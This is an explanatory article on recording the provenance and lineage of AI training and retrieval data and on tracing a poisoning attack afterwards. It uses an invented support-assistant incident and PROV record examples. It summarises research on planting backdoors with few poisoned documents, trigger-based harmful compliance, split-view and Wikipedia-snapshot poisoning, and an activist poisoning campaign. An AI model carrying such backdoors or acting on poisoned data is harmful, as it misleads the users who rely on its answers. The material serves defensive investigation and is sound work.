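# Recording where AI training and retrieval data came from, and using the records after a poisoning attack

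## What provenance and lineage are, and why poisoning makes them matter

Data provenance is the record of where a data item came from, who made or supplied it, and when. Data lineage is the chain of steps and intermediate items that links a data item to its sources and to anything derived from it. Both ideas are older than AI. Museums keep the provenance of paintings, and banks trace the lineage of the figures in their accounts. Both have become pressing for AI because the corpus, the whole collection of items that a model trains on or a system searches, is usually too large for anyone to read through. Strangers wrote much of it, and some of them can still add to it. When the system gives a false or harmful answer, the organisation that runs it needs to find the item that caused the answer and the person who made or supplied that item, sometimes months after the event.

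### One document from author to answer

Suppose a warehouse manager keeps a page on delivery times in her company's internal wiki, and the company runs an AI assistant for customers. On Monday she corrects the page, and the wiki stores the corrected text as version seven. That version is a source revision, which means one particular version of an item in the system it came from. Overnight, a program copies it out of the wiki. A second program strips the menus and formatting and cuts the remaining text into four chunks, which are passages short enough to index and retrieve separately. A third program computes an embedding for each chunk, a list of numbers that represents the chunk's meaning, and stores it in the assistant's search index. On Thursday a customer asks when a parcel will arrive. The system converts the question into an embedding, finds that the second chunk's embedding is closest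 to it, and passes that chunk to a language model, which replies that parcels take three working days.

The page's provenance is the manager's name, the page's address in the wiki, the version number and Monday's time stamp. Its lineage runs from version seven to the cleaned text, from there to the four chunks and their embeddings, and from the second chunk to Thursday's answer.

An organisation can record provenance without lineage, or lineage without provenance. If the company stores each page's author and date but no links between pages and chunks, it knows that the manager wrote about deliveries but cannot tell whether Thursday's customer received her text or somebody else's. If it stores the links but no authors, it can trace the answer back to the page but cannot tell whether a manager or an intruder wrote the sentence.

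Investigators follow lineage in two directions. A backward trace goes from an output or a model to the items and sources behind it, and a forward trace goes from a suspect source to everything that came from it. If the delivery page turns out to be wrong, a backward trace from Thursday's answer leads to version seven, and a forward trace from version seven leads to the other customers who received the same wrong sentence.

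### Three routes into an AI system

Text reaches an AI system through pre-training, fine-tuning or retrieval, and the route largely decides how easily anyone can trace it afterwards.

In pre-training, developers train a language model from scratch to predict the next piece of text in an enormous corpus, most of it from the public web. Each document slightly adjusts the same set of numbers inside the model. Afterward, no part of the model corresponds to the page on delivery times or to any other page, so lineage can show that a document was used in training but not which outputs it influenced.

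Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A developer may use it to turn a raw model into a helpful assistant, and a company may use it to teach that assistant the company's products and tone. These examples also blend into the model, but investigators can search thousands of examples more easily than billions of web pages.

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system answers a question by fetching relevant chunks and giving them to a language model as context, without changing the model itself. The delivery assistant did this on Thursday. The system can log exactly which chunks it fetched for each answer, and an edit to a source document can change the answers within a day.

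Companies usually load documents for retrieval with a connector rather than by hand. A connector is software that logs in to another system, copies or queries its content for an AI system, and keeps doing so as the content changes. Each run, called a sync, picks up whatever people have added, changed or deleted since the last one. Connectors commonly serve wikis, ticket systems, mail and shared drives. People keep editing and deleting content there, so the AI system can end up holding text whose original no longer exists.

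The same item can enter an AI system in more than one way. A support ticket may be in the search index and also be used as a fine-tuning example. Removing it from the index then does not change the model already fine-tuned on it.

### Poisoning and backdoors

Poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training or retrieval data to change an AI system's behaviour. The term has widened with the technology. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes free lists of software risks, called its 2023 entry "Training Data Poisoning". The definition in OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* covers pre-training, fine-tuning and embedding data. According to a summary by Respan (2026), a vendor of tools for testing AI agents, the 2026 entry extends to any point at which a system ingests, transforms, retrieves or reuses data.

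The crudest method is to repeat a false claim many times. In an example from AIhub, a website on AI research, an attacker who wants a model to say that eating lettuce cures cancer puts up many free web pages presenting this as fact. If a developer's crawler collects the pages, the model may repeat the claim to anyone who asks about cancer treatment, so a tester who asks about it can notice the false claim.

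A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants by poisoning and that appears only when a particular trigger is present, such as an odd phrase in the user's question. It is harder to notice because the model behaves as before without the trigger, and so passes routine tests unless the testers already know what to type.

Reading the training data for suspicious passages does not always help either. *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a paper in which researchers trained a model on the benevolent goals of the good Terminator from the second film. When they told the model that the year was 1984, it adopted the malevolent goals of the Terminator from the first film. The model had inferred both the trigger and the behaviour, and the researchers warn that filtering out suspicious data may not prevent this. When inspecting the content reveals nothing wrong, an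 investigator has to look instead at who supplied the examples and when.

An attacker can poison a retrieval system without a trigger or a training run. One false passage can be enough if it closely resembles the questions users ask, because the search step will then retrieve it.

### How few documents an attack needs

The strongest evidence on how many poisoned documents a pre-training attack needs comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and Britain's Alan Turing Institute. They trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The standard amount of training text was about 20 tokens (words or word fragments) per parameter, or about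 260 billion tokens for the largest model. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the standard amount of text, and ran every combination with three random seeds, for 72 models in all.

Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary public text, followed by a trigger phrase and then 400 to 900 tokens drawn at random. A model that had learned the backdoor would produce normal text until the trigger appeared, then gibberish. The researchers chose this harmless behaviour because they could measure it during pre-training, whereas most other backdoors can be observed only after extra tuning. They used perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is, which rises sharply when normal prose turns into random text. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful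 attack.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest but was no harder to poison. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.00016% of the largest model's training data and 0.0035% of the smallest's. Earlier experiments had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the corpus, such as 0.1%. To reach that share for the largest model, an attacker would have to write roughly 155,000 documents of the same length instead of 250.

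Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in attacks that did not involve gibberish. They resumed the training of Pythia, an openly published model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German at a trigger. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their share of the data. They then fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how well that backdoor worked, and the model still refused when given a similar but wrong trigger.

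The study includes one clearly dangerous behaviour, compliance with harmful requests, but the researchers produced it only through fine-tuning, where an attacker has to get examples into a much smaller and more closely managed dataset. Developers often buy this data from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate, though the researchers note that how feasible this is in practice has been studied less. The backdoors they introduced in pre-training made models produce gibberish or switch languages. They did not test whether a pre-training backdoor survives the safety training that developers apply afterwards, and earlier findings on this conflict. They also did not test more complex behaviour, such as an AI agent taking malicious actions in particular circumstances, which might well require more documents. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.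 The figure of 250 documents is therefore a measurement for one simple behaviour in models of up to 13 billion parameters, and it can't be assumed to hold for other attacks or for commercial models.

Other work suggests that small quantities of poisoned data can also do harm without a trigger. AIhub describes an experiment in which researchers replaced 0.001% of the tokens in a popular training dataset with medical misinformation and found the resulting models more likely to spread harmful content. In a corpus of 260 billion tokens, that would be 2.6 million tokens, or around 1,500 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used. This is a larger attack than theirs, but a determined person could produce it with a text generator.

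For record-keeping, the absolute number of bad documents is what matters. Many organisations describe their data by the dataset, with one entry for a web crawl and another for a purchased collection, each listing a supplier and a date. Such an entry can be accurate and still leave an investigator searching 155 million documents for 250 bad ones. To narrow the search, the records have to describe individual items, or groups small enough to examine, and include details that an attacker's items are likely to share, such as an account, a website or a week of arrival.

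### Poisoning outside the laboratory

How often attackers poison working systems is much less clear. In August, OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its Top 10 risks for applications built on large language models, and for the first time it compared practitioners' opinions with recorded incidents. According to the security vendor Invicti's account of the list, *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), OWASP gathered 7,714 incidents from public databases, 6,639 of them detailed enough to classify. The incidents counted for a quarter of the ranking and a community vote for the rest. Data and model poisoning came fifth, down from fourth in 2025.

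That rank is weak evidence of how common poisoning is, because it rests mostly on the vote, and OWASP's announcement gives no figure for poisoning's share of the incidents. Poisoning dropped one place because excessive agency, the risk that an AI system holds more permissions than its task requires, rose from sixth to third and pushed both supply-chain risk and poisoning down by one.

Public incident counts can be low for reasons unrelated to how dangerous an attack is. Prompt injection, in which text that a model reads alters its behaviour against the developer's intentions, tops OWASP's list of LLM risks, but it would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation that security teams work hard to stop injection, so fewer clear-cut cases reach a public database.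 Poisoning is probably undercounted for a different reason. A company has nothing to report if it never encounters the trigger or if it mistakes a false answer for an ordinary model error.

Vectra AI's *Data poisoning* states that none of the analyst or survey sources it checked gave a figure for how often poisoning occurs, even though the company sells security products and would presumably gain from an alarming number. It does cite malware that researchers discovered in May 2026 in the top-trending model repository on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. However, malicious code in a repository is a different attack from false data in a corpus.

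Evidence that people intend to poison AI models is easier to find. Red Hot Cyber's *Poisoning AI Data* (12 January 2026) describes Poison Fountain, a campaign that people directly involved in AI development started in order to weaken AI models and draw attention to their vulnerability. The organisers ask website owners to link to pages of incorrect or harmful information prepared for the campaign. Automated crawlers follow the links and collect the pages for training data, and the organisers hope this will degrade the resulting models. The appeal does not prove that any model has been harmed, and AI developers may filter the pages out. But a crawler could reach poisoned pages from otherwise ordinary websites, so a developer who wanted to find them later would need the exact address of each page and preferably the link that led to it.

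### The example company

A company's own systems are a smaller target than the public web, but they are often easier to write to. An invented business, called the example company here, has a support assistant that uses retrieval to answer customers. Its connectors draw on 40,000 wiki pages, 900,000 support tickets and 60,000 files on a shared drive. The system has split these 1,000,000 items into 4,000,000 chunks. On the 1st of each month, the company also fine-tunes the assistant's model on 50,000 examples of questions and approved answers. Staff compile some of these examples from recent tickets and wiki pages. Only employees can edit the wiki, but any customer can open a ticket.

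| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 3–9 March | An outside customer account opens 30 tickets containing a false instruction: refund any purchase in full, at any time, without proof of purchase |
| 12 March | An employee pastes the text of one ticket into a wiki page |
| 1 April | The company fine-tunes the model on 50,000 examples |
| 15 April | A retention rule deletes the 30 tickets |
| 1 May | The company fine-tunes the model on 50,000 examples again |
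| 20 May | A user reports that the assistant has given the false refund answer |

The 30 tickets are 0.003% of the company's items. The attacker submitted the text through the ticket form, without breaking into anything, and the connector copied it along with everything else. The employee who pasted it on 12 March took it for a genuine policy notice, but pasting it moved the attacker's words from a system that any customer can write to into one that the company treats as authoritative.

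When the user's report arrives on 20 May, 78 days have passed since the first ticket and 35 since the deletion. The company has fine-tuned its model twice in the meantime, and either set of examples may contain the false instruction. The wiki is the only one of the three source systems that still holds the text, and its version history lists the employee as the author.

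## Deciding what to record and in how much detail

On 20 May, the example company's investigators can work only with what the company chose to record in March. The 30 tickets no longer exist, so if the company did not record which account opened them and when the connector copied them, nobody can add those details now. An organisation therefore has to decide what to record before it has anything to investigate.

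### The PROV model

Tickets, wiki pages and training files come from different systems, each with its own names for authors and versions, so a shared vocabulary helps. The most general one is PROV, which the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the body that publishes the web's technical standards, adopted in 2013. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) defines three types of thing:

- An entity is a physical, digital or conceptual thing with some fixed aspects, such as one version of a ticket.
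- An activity occurs over a period of time and acts on entities. A sync is an activity.
- An agent bears some responsibility for an entity or an activity. It can be a person, an organisation or running software.

Named relations connect entities, activities and agents. The relation wasGeneratedBy links an entity to the activity that produced it, wasDerivedFrom links it to an earlier entity it came from, and wasAttributedTo links it to the agent responsible for it. W3C put the names in the past tense because a provenance record describes what has already happened.

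The customer account opened the first of the 30 tickets on 3 March, and the connector copied it early the next morning. The ticket's record could look like the example below, which uses PROV-N, a notation that W3C designed for human readers. The prefix "ex:" marks the company's own names, and the numbers, times and shortened hash are invented.

```
entity(ex:ticket-48213-v1, [ prov:type="ticket" ])
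entity(ex:item-48213-v1, [ ex:sha256="9f2c..." ])
agent(ex:account-7731, [ ex:kind="customer account" ])
agent(ex:ticket-connector, [ prov:type='prov:SoftwareAgent' ])
activity(ex:sync-0304, 2026-03-04T02:00:00, 2026-03-04T02:40:00)

wasGeneratedBy(ex:ticket-48213-v1, -, 2026-03-03T14:12:00)
wasAttributedTo(ex:ticket-48213-v1, ex:account-7731)
used(ex:sync-0304, ex:ticket-48213-v1, 2026-03-04T02:11:00)
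wasGeneratedBy(ex:item-48213-v1, ex:sync-0304, 2026-03-04T02:11:01)
wasDerivedFrom(ex:item-48213-v1, ex:ticket-48213-v1)
wasAssociatedWith(ex:sync-0304, ex:ticket-connector, -)
```

The record contains two entities because the ticket in the ticket system and the copy in the company's corpus are separate things, and one can outlast the other. When the retention rule deletes the original on 15 April, the company adds one line:

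```
wasInvalidatedBy(ex:ticket-48213-v1, ex:retention-run, 2026-04-15T03:00:00)
```

The description of the ticket stays in the record after the ticket is gone. W3C's example of this relation is a Picasso painting destroyed in a plane accident.

An activity can use something without its output being derived from it. W3C gives the example of an artist who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas, so the activity of painting used the paint, but the picture does not derive from it. Suppose the company's staff search all 900,000 tickets and compile a few thousand fine-tuning examples from them. A record that the job read the ticket archive and produced the examples would be accurate, but an investigator could not use it to find the examples that came from the 30 false tickets. To make that possible, the company has to store a wasDerivedFrom link for each example.

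The record can attribute the ticket only to an account, because that is all the company knows, and whoever typed the text may have stolen that account. PROV also lets an organisation record who made the provenance statements. The organisation can group the statements into a named bundle, treat the bundle as an entity and attribute it to the connector or to an employee, but proving that attribution requires a digital signature.

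### Eight fields for every item

PROV provides types and relations, but each organisation must choose which details to attach to them. Eight fields are a workable minimum for an item in an AI corpus.

| Field | Entry for the ticket | Use in an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Ticket system, ticket 48213 | Finding the original, or the system that held it |
| Source revision | Version 1 | Separating the text that the connector copied from later edits |
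| Author | Customer account 7731 | Finding everything else from the same account |
| Time created | 3 March, 14:12 | Spotting a burst of similar submissions |
| Time fetched | 4 March, 02:11 | Dating the earliest answer that the item could have affected |
| Content hash | 9f2c... | Checking whether two copies are identical |
| Licence or permission | Customer terms, support and training use | Deciding whether the company may use or keep the text |
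| Collecting process | Ticket connector, sync of 4 March | Finding everything that the same run brought in |

A document's creation time comes from the source system, or sometimes from the author's own computer, and an attacker may be able to falsify it. The fetch time comes from the company's connector. If the two times are far apart, either the document is old or somebody has backdated it.

The author field identifies whoever submitted a version, who may not have written the text. For the wiki page of 12 March, it contains the employee's name, and the connector cannot detect that she copied the instruction from a ticket. PROV can record such copying as quotation, a type of derivation, but someone would have to notice it first.

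A content hash is a short fingerprint computed from an item's bytes, and it changes if any byte changes. It would not connect the ticket to the wiki page either, because the page has other text around the pasted passage. Investigators also can't recover the deleted ticket's text from its hash, though if an employee saved a copy, they can hash it to confirm that it matches what the connector fetched. The company therefore needs to decide whether it may lawfully keep the text as well as the hash for content that outsiders can write and a retention rule will soon delete.

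Some details will be missing, particularly for data that a company has bought. Collectors should write "unknown" for these instead of leaving a blank or guessing, so that an investigator can tell that someone looked for the detail and couldn't find it.

### Why an address does not identify content

Storing only an item's web address saves space, but an attacker can exploit this, as Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. They studied collections such as LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million captioned images. The maintainers of such lists publish the images' addresses but not the images, because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. Anyone training on the collection has to download each image from its original website, possibly years after the maintainers looked at it.

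In the meantime, a website's owner may let its domain name expire. Whoever buys the name next can put any picture at the listed address, while the caption and the address in the list stay the same. The researchers called this split-view poisoning because the maintainer and the later user see different content at the same address.

Researchers searched ten datasets for images on expired domains and checked what the domains cost. At July 2023 prices, an attacker could control at least 0.01% of the images in each dataset for under $60 a year. In LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images. The researchers then bought several domains from each dataset and logged the requests without serving any images. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned.

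To test whether a model would learn from such images, they replaced 1,000 pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M, 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained an image model on it. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen picture in 60% of trials. They found no sign that anyone else had carried out the attack. In an older dataset, only one domain fitted the pattern, and it belonged to a speculator who was serving advertisements.

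As a remedy, Carlini and colleagues proposed publishing a hash of each image alongside its address. The download program recomputes the hash and discards any image that doesn't match. The maintainers of six datasets adopted this after the researchers contacted them. Two older collections of face photographs already included hashes, but nearly all the third-party download programs for them ignored the hashes.

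A strict hash check also rejects images that have changed for innocent reasons. A site may recompress its pictures, resize them or upload sharper versions, and each of these changes the hash. The researchers had kept the original 3.3 million images from a 2018 dataset. In 2023, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash. A strict check would have rejected the other 1.8 million, probably almost all of them harmless. A perceptual hash, which is designed to stay the same when a picture changes slightly, would keep more of them, but an attacker can alter a poisoned picture until it passes that test.

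How to treat a mismatch therefore depends on the source. If a developer is downloading a fixed list, a changed item is no longer the one the maintainer listed, so the developer can drop it. People are supposed to edit the pages of a company wiki, so when a page's hash changes, the connector should record a new source revision.

The same study describes an attack after which the address, the website's owner and eventually the text would all look normal. Wikipedia's operators publish copies of the whole encyclopedia twice a month, and AI developers train on these copies. The copying process visits articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can make a false edit shortly before it reaches a given article. Volunteers may remove the edit within minutes, but it stays in the copy. The researchers estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles this way, but noted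 that edit limits and account bans would probably prevent anything on that scale. An investigator who has only the address will find nothing wrong with the live article, but with the revision number she can open the exact text that was copied and see which account wrote it.

### Datasets, files, items and chunks

An organisation can keep these fields for a whole dataset, or for each file, item or chunk. The table compares what the example company could find out on 20 May at each level, if each record takes 500 bytes and the company saves one file a day from each of its three source systems.

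| Level | Number of records | Storage | Question that the records can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 3 | 1.5 KB | Which systems supply the assistant, and who may write to them? |
| File | About 1,100 a year | 0.5 MB a year | On which day did the false text arrive? |
| Item | 1,000,000 | 500 MB | Which account wrote it, and what else did that account write? |
| Chunk | 4,000,000 | 2 GB | Which passage did the assistant retrieve, and from which item? |

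The most detailed option takes 4,000,000 × 500 bytes = 2,000,000,000 bytes, or 2 GB. By comparison, the search index already needs 16 GB for its embeddings if each is a list of 1,000 four-byte numbers. The company can reduce the 2 GB to 900 MB by storing the author, licence and times once per item instead of repeating them for every chunk. Each item then takes 500 bytes and each chunk takes 100 bytes, enough for an identifier, a hash and a link to the item.

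New versions add little to this. If people edited every item once a month, far more often than they edit closed tickets, a year of full chunk records would take 24 GB. Item records for a pre-training corpus of 155 million documents, the scale of the largest in Souly and colleagues' experiments, would need only about 78 GB.

Storage is thus a poor reason to keep records only at dataset level, but there are better ones. Engineers have to make every program that filters, merges or splits the data pass on the identifiers, and if one program drops them, the items can no longer be traced to their source. Item records often contain personal data, such as the names of employees and customers, which the company then has to protect and may have to delete on request. Sellers of data may not provide authors or dates for individual items.

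Dataset documentation can also provide information that item records cannot, such as why someone collected the data, which groups of people or kinds of text are missing from it, how annotators labelled it and what uses its creators had in mind. A buyer can read the documentation before signing a contract. If a supplier turns out to be dishonest, a dataset record is enough to find and withdraw the whole collection that came from that supplier.

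Item records are worth storing when only a few items are bad. With a dataset record alone, the example company would have to remove all 900,000 tickets or read through them to find the 30 bad ones. Item records let it find those 30 by account and keep the rest of the data, which is worth far more than the 500 MB of storage the records use.

The company can therefore sensibly choose the level of detail for each source by who can write to it. A finished collection that came from one supplier and that nobody can edit may need only a dataset record and a hash for each file. The company should keep item records for tickets, and also for wiki pages because customers' words can end up in them. It also needs chunk records for everything in the search index, but these can be short.

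### Documentation formats

Most published formats for this information go no finer than the dataset or the file. The oldest in wide use is the datasheet, proposed by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, in which a dataset's creators answer questions in prose about its motivation, composition, collection, processing, uses, distribution and maintenance. Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Data Provenance Initiative*, point out that datasheets become unwieldy when a developer combines hundreds of datasets, because a person has to read each one. They propose instead a Data Provenance Card, a structured summary that software generates. A developer who merges two collections can join their cards and search or filter the result.

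The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, wrote provenance standards that the standards body OASIS is now developing further. The standards include fields for where a dataset came from, how its issuer produced it and what others may do with it. Croissant, from the industry consortium MLCommons, is a machine-readable description that accompanies a dataset. It lists the files, can include a hash for each, and describes how their records are laid out so that software can load them.

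SPDX and CycloneDX come from software security, where companies use them to write a software bill of materials, a list of the components in a program. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) describes how both have expanded to cover AI. SPDX now has profiles that represent datasets, models and the relationships between them, and CycloneDX has a version that treats a model as a component with its own provenance and licence obligations.

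| Format | Main contents | Usual level | Use after a poisoning attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Prose answers about purpose, collection and processing | Dataset | Learning who collected the data and how |
| Data & Trust Alliance standards | Fixed fields for source, provenance and permitted use | Dataset | Identifying the supplier and the date of issue |
| Croissant | Description, list of files and structure of records | Dataset and file | Checking files against their published hashes |
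| SPDX and CycloneDX | Components, licences and relationships | Dataset and model | Finding models that depend on a suspect dataset |
| PROV | Entities, activities, agents and relations | Any | Following individual items in either direction |

These formats serve different purposes, so a company may need more than one. The example company could keep its item and chunk records in an ordinary database, with PROV's relations as the links between tables, and produce a bill of materials for customers who ask what its model contains. With only the bill of materials, it would have an entry for "support tickets" but couldn't find 30 specific tickets.

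### How reliable published records are

A developer who downloads a dataset usually relies on information that someone else typed into a form. The best evidence on how reliable these entries are is about licences, because researchers can compare the licence listed on a hosting site with the one the dataset's creators chose.

Mahari and colleagues, a team of lawyers and machine-learning researchers, traced 1,858 fine-tuning text datasets from 44 popular collections back through papers, code repositories and websites. No licence was listed for 72% of the datasets on GitHub, 70% on Papers with Code and 69% on Hugging Face. By checking the creators' own statements, the team reduced the share without a licence to about 30%, so the people who republished the data had often left out licence information that existed.

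The team also reports that the sites described the permitted use too permissively in 29% of cases on GitHub, 27% on Hugging Face and 16% on Papers with Code. Those figures include many datasets for which a site gave no licence although the creators had set restrictions, so they overstate how often labels were false. On Hugging Face, 122 of the 1,858 datasets, or 7%, had a label allowing commercial use although the creators had limited them to non-commercial or academic use. Missing entries were a much bigger problem than wrong ones. The team suspects that wrong labels often arose because contributors mistook the licence on a project's code for the licence on its data.

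A second audit from the same initiative, *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024), also examined the terms of the websites and models from which the data came. It covered 3,916 datasets (3,717 of text, 95 of speech and 104 of video). Only 25% of the text datasets had a non-commercial licence, but 99.8% of the text, measured in tokens, came from at least one source with a non-commercial restriction. The figures for speech were 33% of datasets and 78% of hours, and for video 32% of datasets and 99% of hours. Across all three, the dataset's licence was inconsistent with its sources' restrictions for more than 55% of the content.

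More recent work finds similar gaps on Hugging Face. Jewitt and colleagues looked at 1,015 datasets labelled with one of three common permissive licences, all of which require anyone who redistributes the material to include the licence text. They found that 96.5% of the datasets lacked it. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) reports that 7.1% of Hugging Face models declare their training data, and nobody knows whether the developers who do so are more careful than the rest.

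These audits checked licences, not authors or revisions, and a dataset with the wrong licence may contain no poison. They are still relevant to poisoning because a licence is one of the easiest details to record. It is a single entry for a whole dataset, and creators have a legal reason to get it right. If licences are lost this often when people repackage data, details such as the contributor's account or the week of collection are probably lost at least as often.

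Later research can't always recover missing details either. Mahari and colleagues had to use each dataset's publication date in place of its collection date, and a publication date shows only that the text is no newer than that. Volunteers went through about 500 academic papers by hand to identify the original sources. An investigator dealing with a live incident doesn't have time for this, so a company that takes in outside data should fill in its own fields when the data arrives and mark which ones rely on what the supplier said.

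### What official texts require

Governments and security bodies want records of AI data for different reasons, and only some of their documents would help the example company on 20 May.

In May 2025 the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2025) issued the most useful guidance, written with the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies advise organisations to trace where data originated and log its path through an AI system. Organisations should keep these records in a signed database where people can add entries but not change existing ones. Whoever revises data should sign the revision, and a lasting change should go in as a new entry with a note of what changed. Operators should check the database's certificate before each training run and, if the check fails, stop the training and audit the database.

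An investigator could use nearly all of this. One stated purpose of the provenance database is to help identify the sources of maliciously modified data. The agencies also recommend publishing and checking hashes, and cite the study by Carlini and colleagues for the attacks that hashes prevent. They recommend that buyers ask suppliers to certify their data as free from known compromised material, but this would help less after an attack, because the certificate covers only what the supplier knew when it signed and doesn't identify specific items. The guidance is not legally binding, and it doesn't prescribe which fields to record for each item.

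OWASP's *GenAI Data Security Risks & Mitigations 2026* (2026), published in March, covers a wider range of data, from training and fine-tuning sets to user prompts and model outputs. OWASP urges security teams to build testing, constant monitoring and validation into AI systems from the earliest stages of development. Monitoring prompts and outputs matters to a company that relies on retrieval, because a backward trace has to start from a stored answer.

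In the European Union, Article 10 of the AI Act sets rules for the data used to train, validate and test high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Developers' data governance must cover how they collected the data, where it originated and how they prepared it, including labelling, cleaning and updating. Such records would help an investigator, although a developer might comply by describing only whole datasets. An amending law has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). A customer-support assistant would not normally count as high-risk.

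Article 53(1)(d) of the same Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content they used for training. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of models already on the market before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The summary is mainly for copyright holders and others who want to know whether a model's developer used their material.

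California's AB 2013 has a similar purpose. Since 1 January 2026, developers of generative AI systems available to Californians have had to post on their websites a high-level summary of their training data. The summary covers the datasets' sources or owners, their approximate size, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, and when the data was collected. The law also applies to companies that substantially modify a system, including by fine-tuning, so the example company might have to publish a summary.

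Public summaries can help when a widely used dataset turns out to contain poison, because a company that has bought a model can look up whether the developer named that dataset and ask for details. They would not help with the false refund answer. The example company could truthfully state that it fine-tunes its model on support tickets and wiki pages, and its investigators would still not know which account opened the 30 tickets.

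## Keeping the record intact through filtering, merging, chunking and training

Ticket 48213 arrives in the example company's corpus with all eight fields filled in. Before its text can reach a customer, programs extract it, compare it with other tickets, split it into chunks and convert the chunks into numbers. Another job may copy the ticket into a training set. Most of these programs write a new file, and the ticket's identifier can get lost each time.

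Every step can preserve the record in much the same way. The program that runs the step gives its output a new identifier, links the output to every item it came from, and records its own version and settings.

| Step | Input and output | What to write down |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing | A raw file becomes plain text | Hashes of both, parser version and settings |
| Filtering | A pool of items becomes a smaller pool | The rule or model that decided, its version, scores, identifiers of rejected items |
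| Deduplication | Repeated texts become one item | Every source of the text, matching method, rule for choosing the copy |
| Merging | Several datasets become one | Version of each dataset, original identifier of each item |
| Labelling | An item gains a label or an approved answer | Who or what labelled it, when, under which instructions, any earlier label |
| Chunking | A text becomes several passages | Source revision, start and end positions, chunking settings |
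| Embedding | A chunk becomes a list of numbers | Chunk identifier and hash, embedding model and version |
| Sampling | A pool becomes a training set | Selection rule, random seed, how often each example appears |
| Training | A training set and a base model become a new model | Snapshot, code, settings, order of examples |

### Parsing and filtering

A parser extracts plain text from a web page, a PDF or a ticket. It may pick up words that a reader of the original can't see, such as white text on a white background, so an investigator who opens the original finds nothing wrong. If the company stored the parser's version and hashes of both the raw file and the extracted text, she can run the same parser on a saved copy and confirm that it produces the text the model received.

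Filtering usually leaves accepted items unchanged, and they tend to keep their identifiers. Rejected items disappear from the record, and in a web corpus they are the great majority. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an openly documented language model, describes filtering 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, down to 38.8 billion. After an attack, an investigator would want to know how many of the attacker's pages the filters stopped and which rules the others passed. A 32-byte hash for each of the 213.8 billion rejected documents would take 6.8 TB. A large developer might therefore keep only counts for each website and rule, while the example company can store every identifier.

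### Deduplication

Crawlers visit the same pages repeatedly, and websites copy each other. Developers remove the repeats because they waste training time and make a model more likely to memorise text. *Dolma* (2024), an open training corpus, first removed repeated web addresses, which eliminated 53.2% of the documents. It then removed 14.9% of the remaining documents, mostly identical pages at different addresses, and finally 18.7% of the paragraphs.

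To remove exact copies, a program computes a hash of each text and keeps one text per hash. If the 30 false tickets have identical wording, the program keeps one and drops 29. If the record covers only the kept ticket, an investigator sees what looks like one confused customer instead of 30 submissions in a week. A forward trace from any of the other 29 tickets doesn't reach the dataset, although their words are in it. If she deletes the kept ticket and rebuilds the dataset from the company's stored copies, the program keeps one of the remaining 29, which puts the false instruction back in the dataset.

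The company can avoid this by storing the text once and its sources separately:

```
text 9f2c...   kept as item-48213-v1   match: exact
  source: ticket 48213 v1   account 7731   fetched 4 March
  source: 29 more tickets   account 7731   fetched 4-10 March
```

In the real record, each of the 29 tickets has its own line. The text stays in the dataset until the company has withdrawn every source on the list.

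Some developers already keep part of this information, for reasons unrelated to security. Repetition can be a sign of quality, so *LLM360 K2* (2025) stores the number of duplicates found for each document, and *xGen-small Technical Report* (2025) describes counting how many crawls and how many different websites a document appeared in. From a count of 30, an investigator would notice the burst of tickets, but not which account opened them. Full lists of the copies take more storage. In *Olmo 3*, deduplication cut the web corpus from 38.7 billion to 9.7 billion documents, and a 100-byte entry for each of the 29 billion removed copies would take 2.9 TB.

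The record also depends on which duplicate is kept. The developers of Olmo 3 kept the most recently crawled copy of near-identical documents, and so did the developers of the Japanese corpus described in *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024). This favours fresh text, but the oldest copy is usually the best lead to the original author. If the example company applied the rule to chunks, and the passage pasted on 12 March filled a chunk by itself, the wiki's copy would replace the tickets' copies and the employee would be the only author on record.

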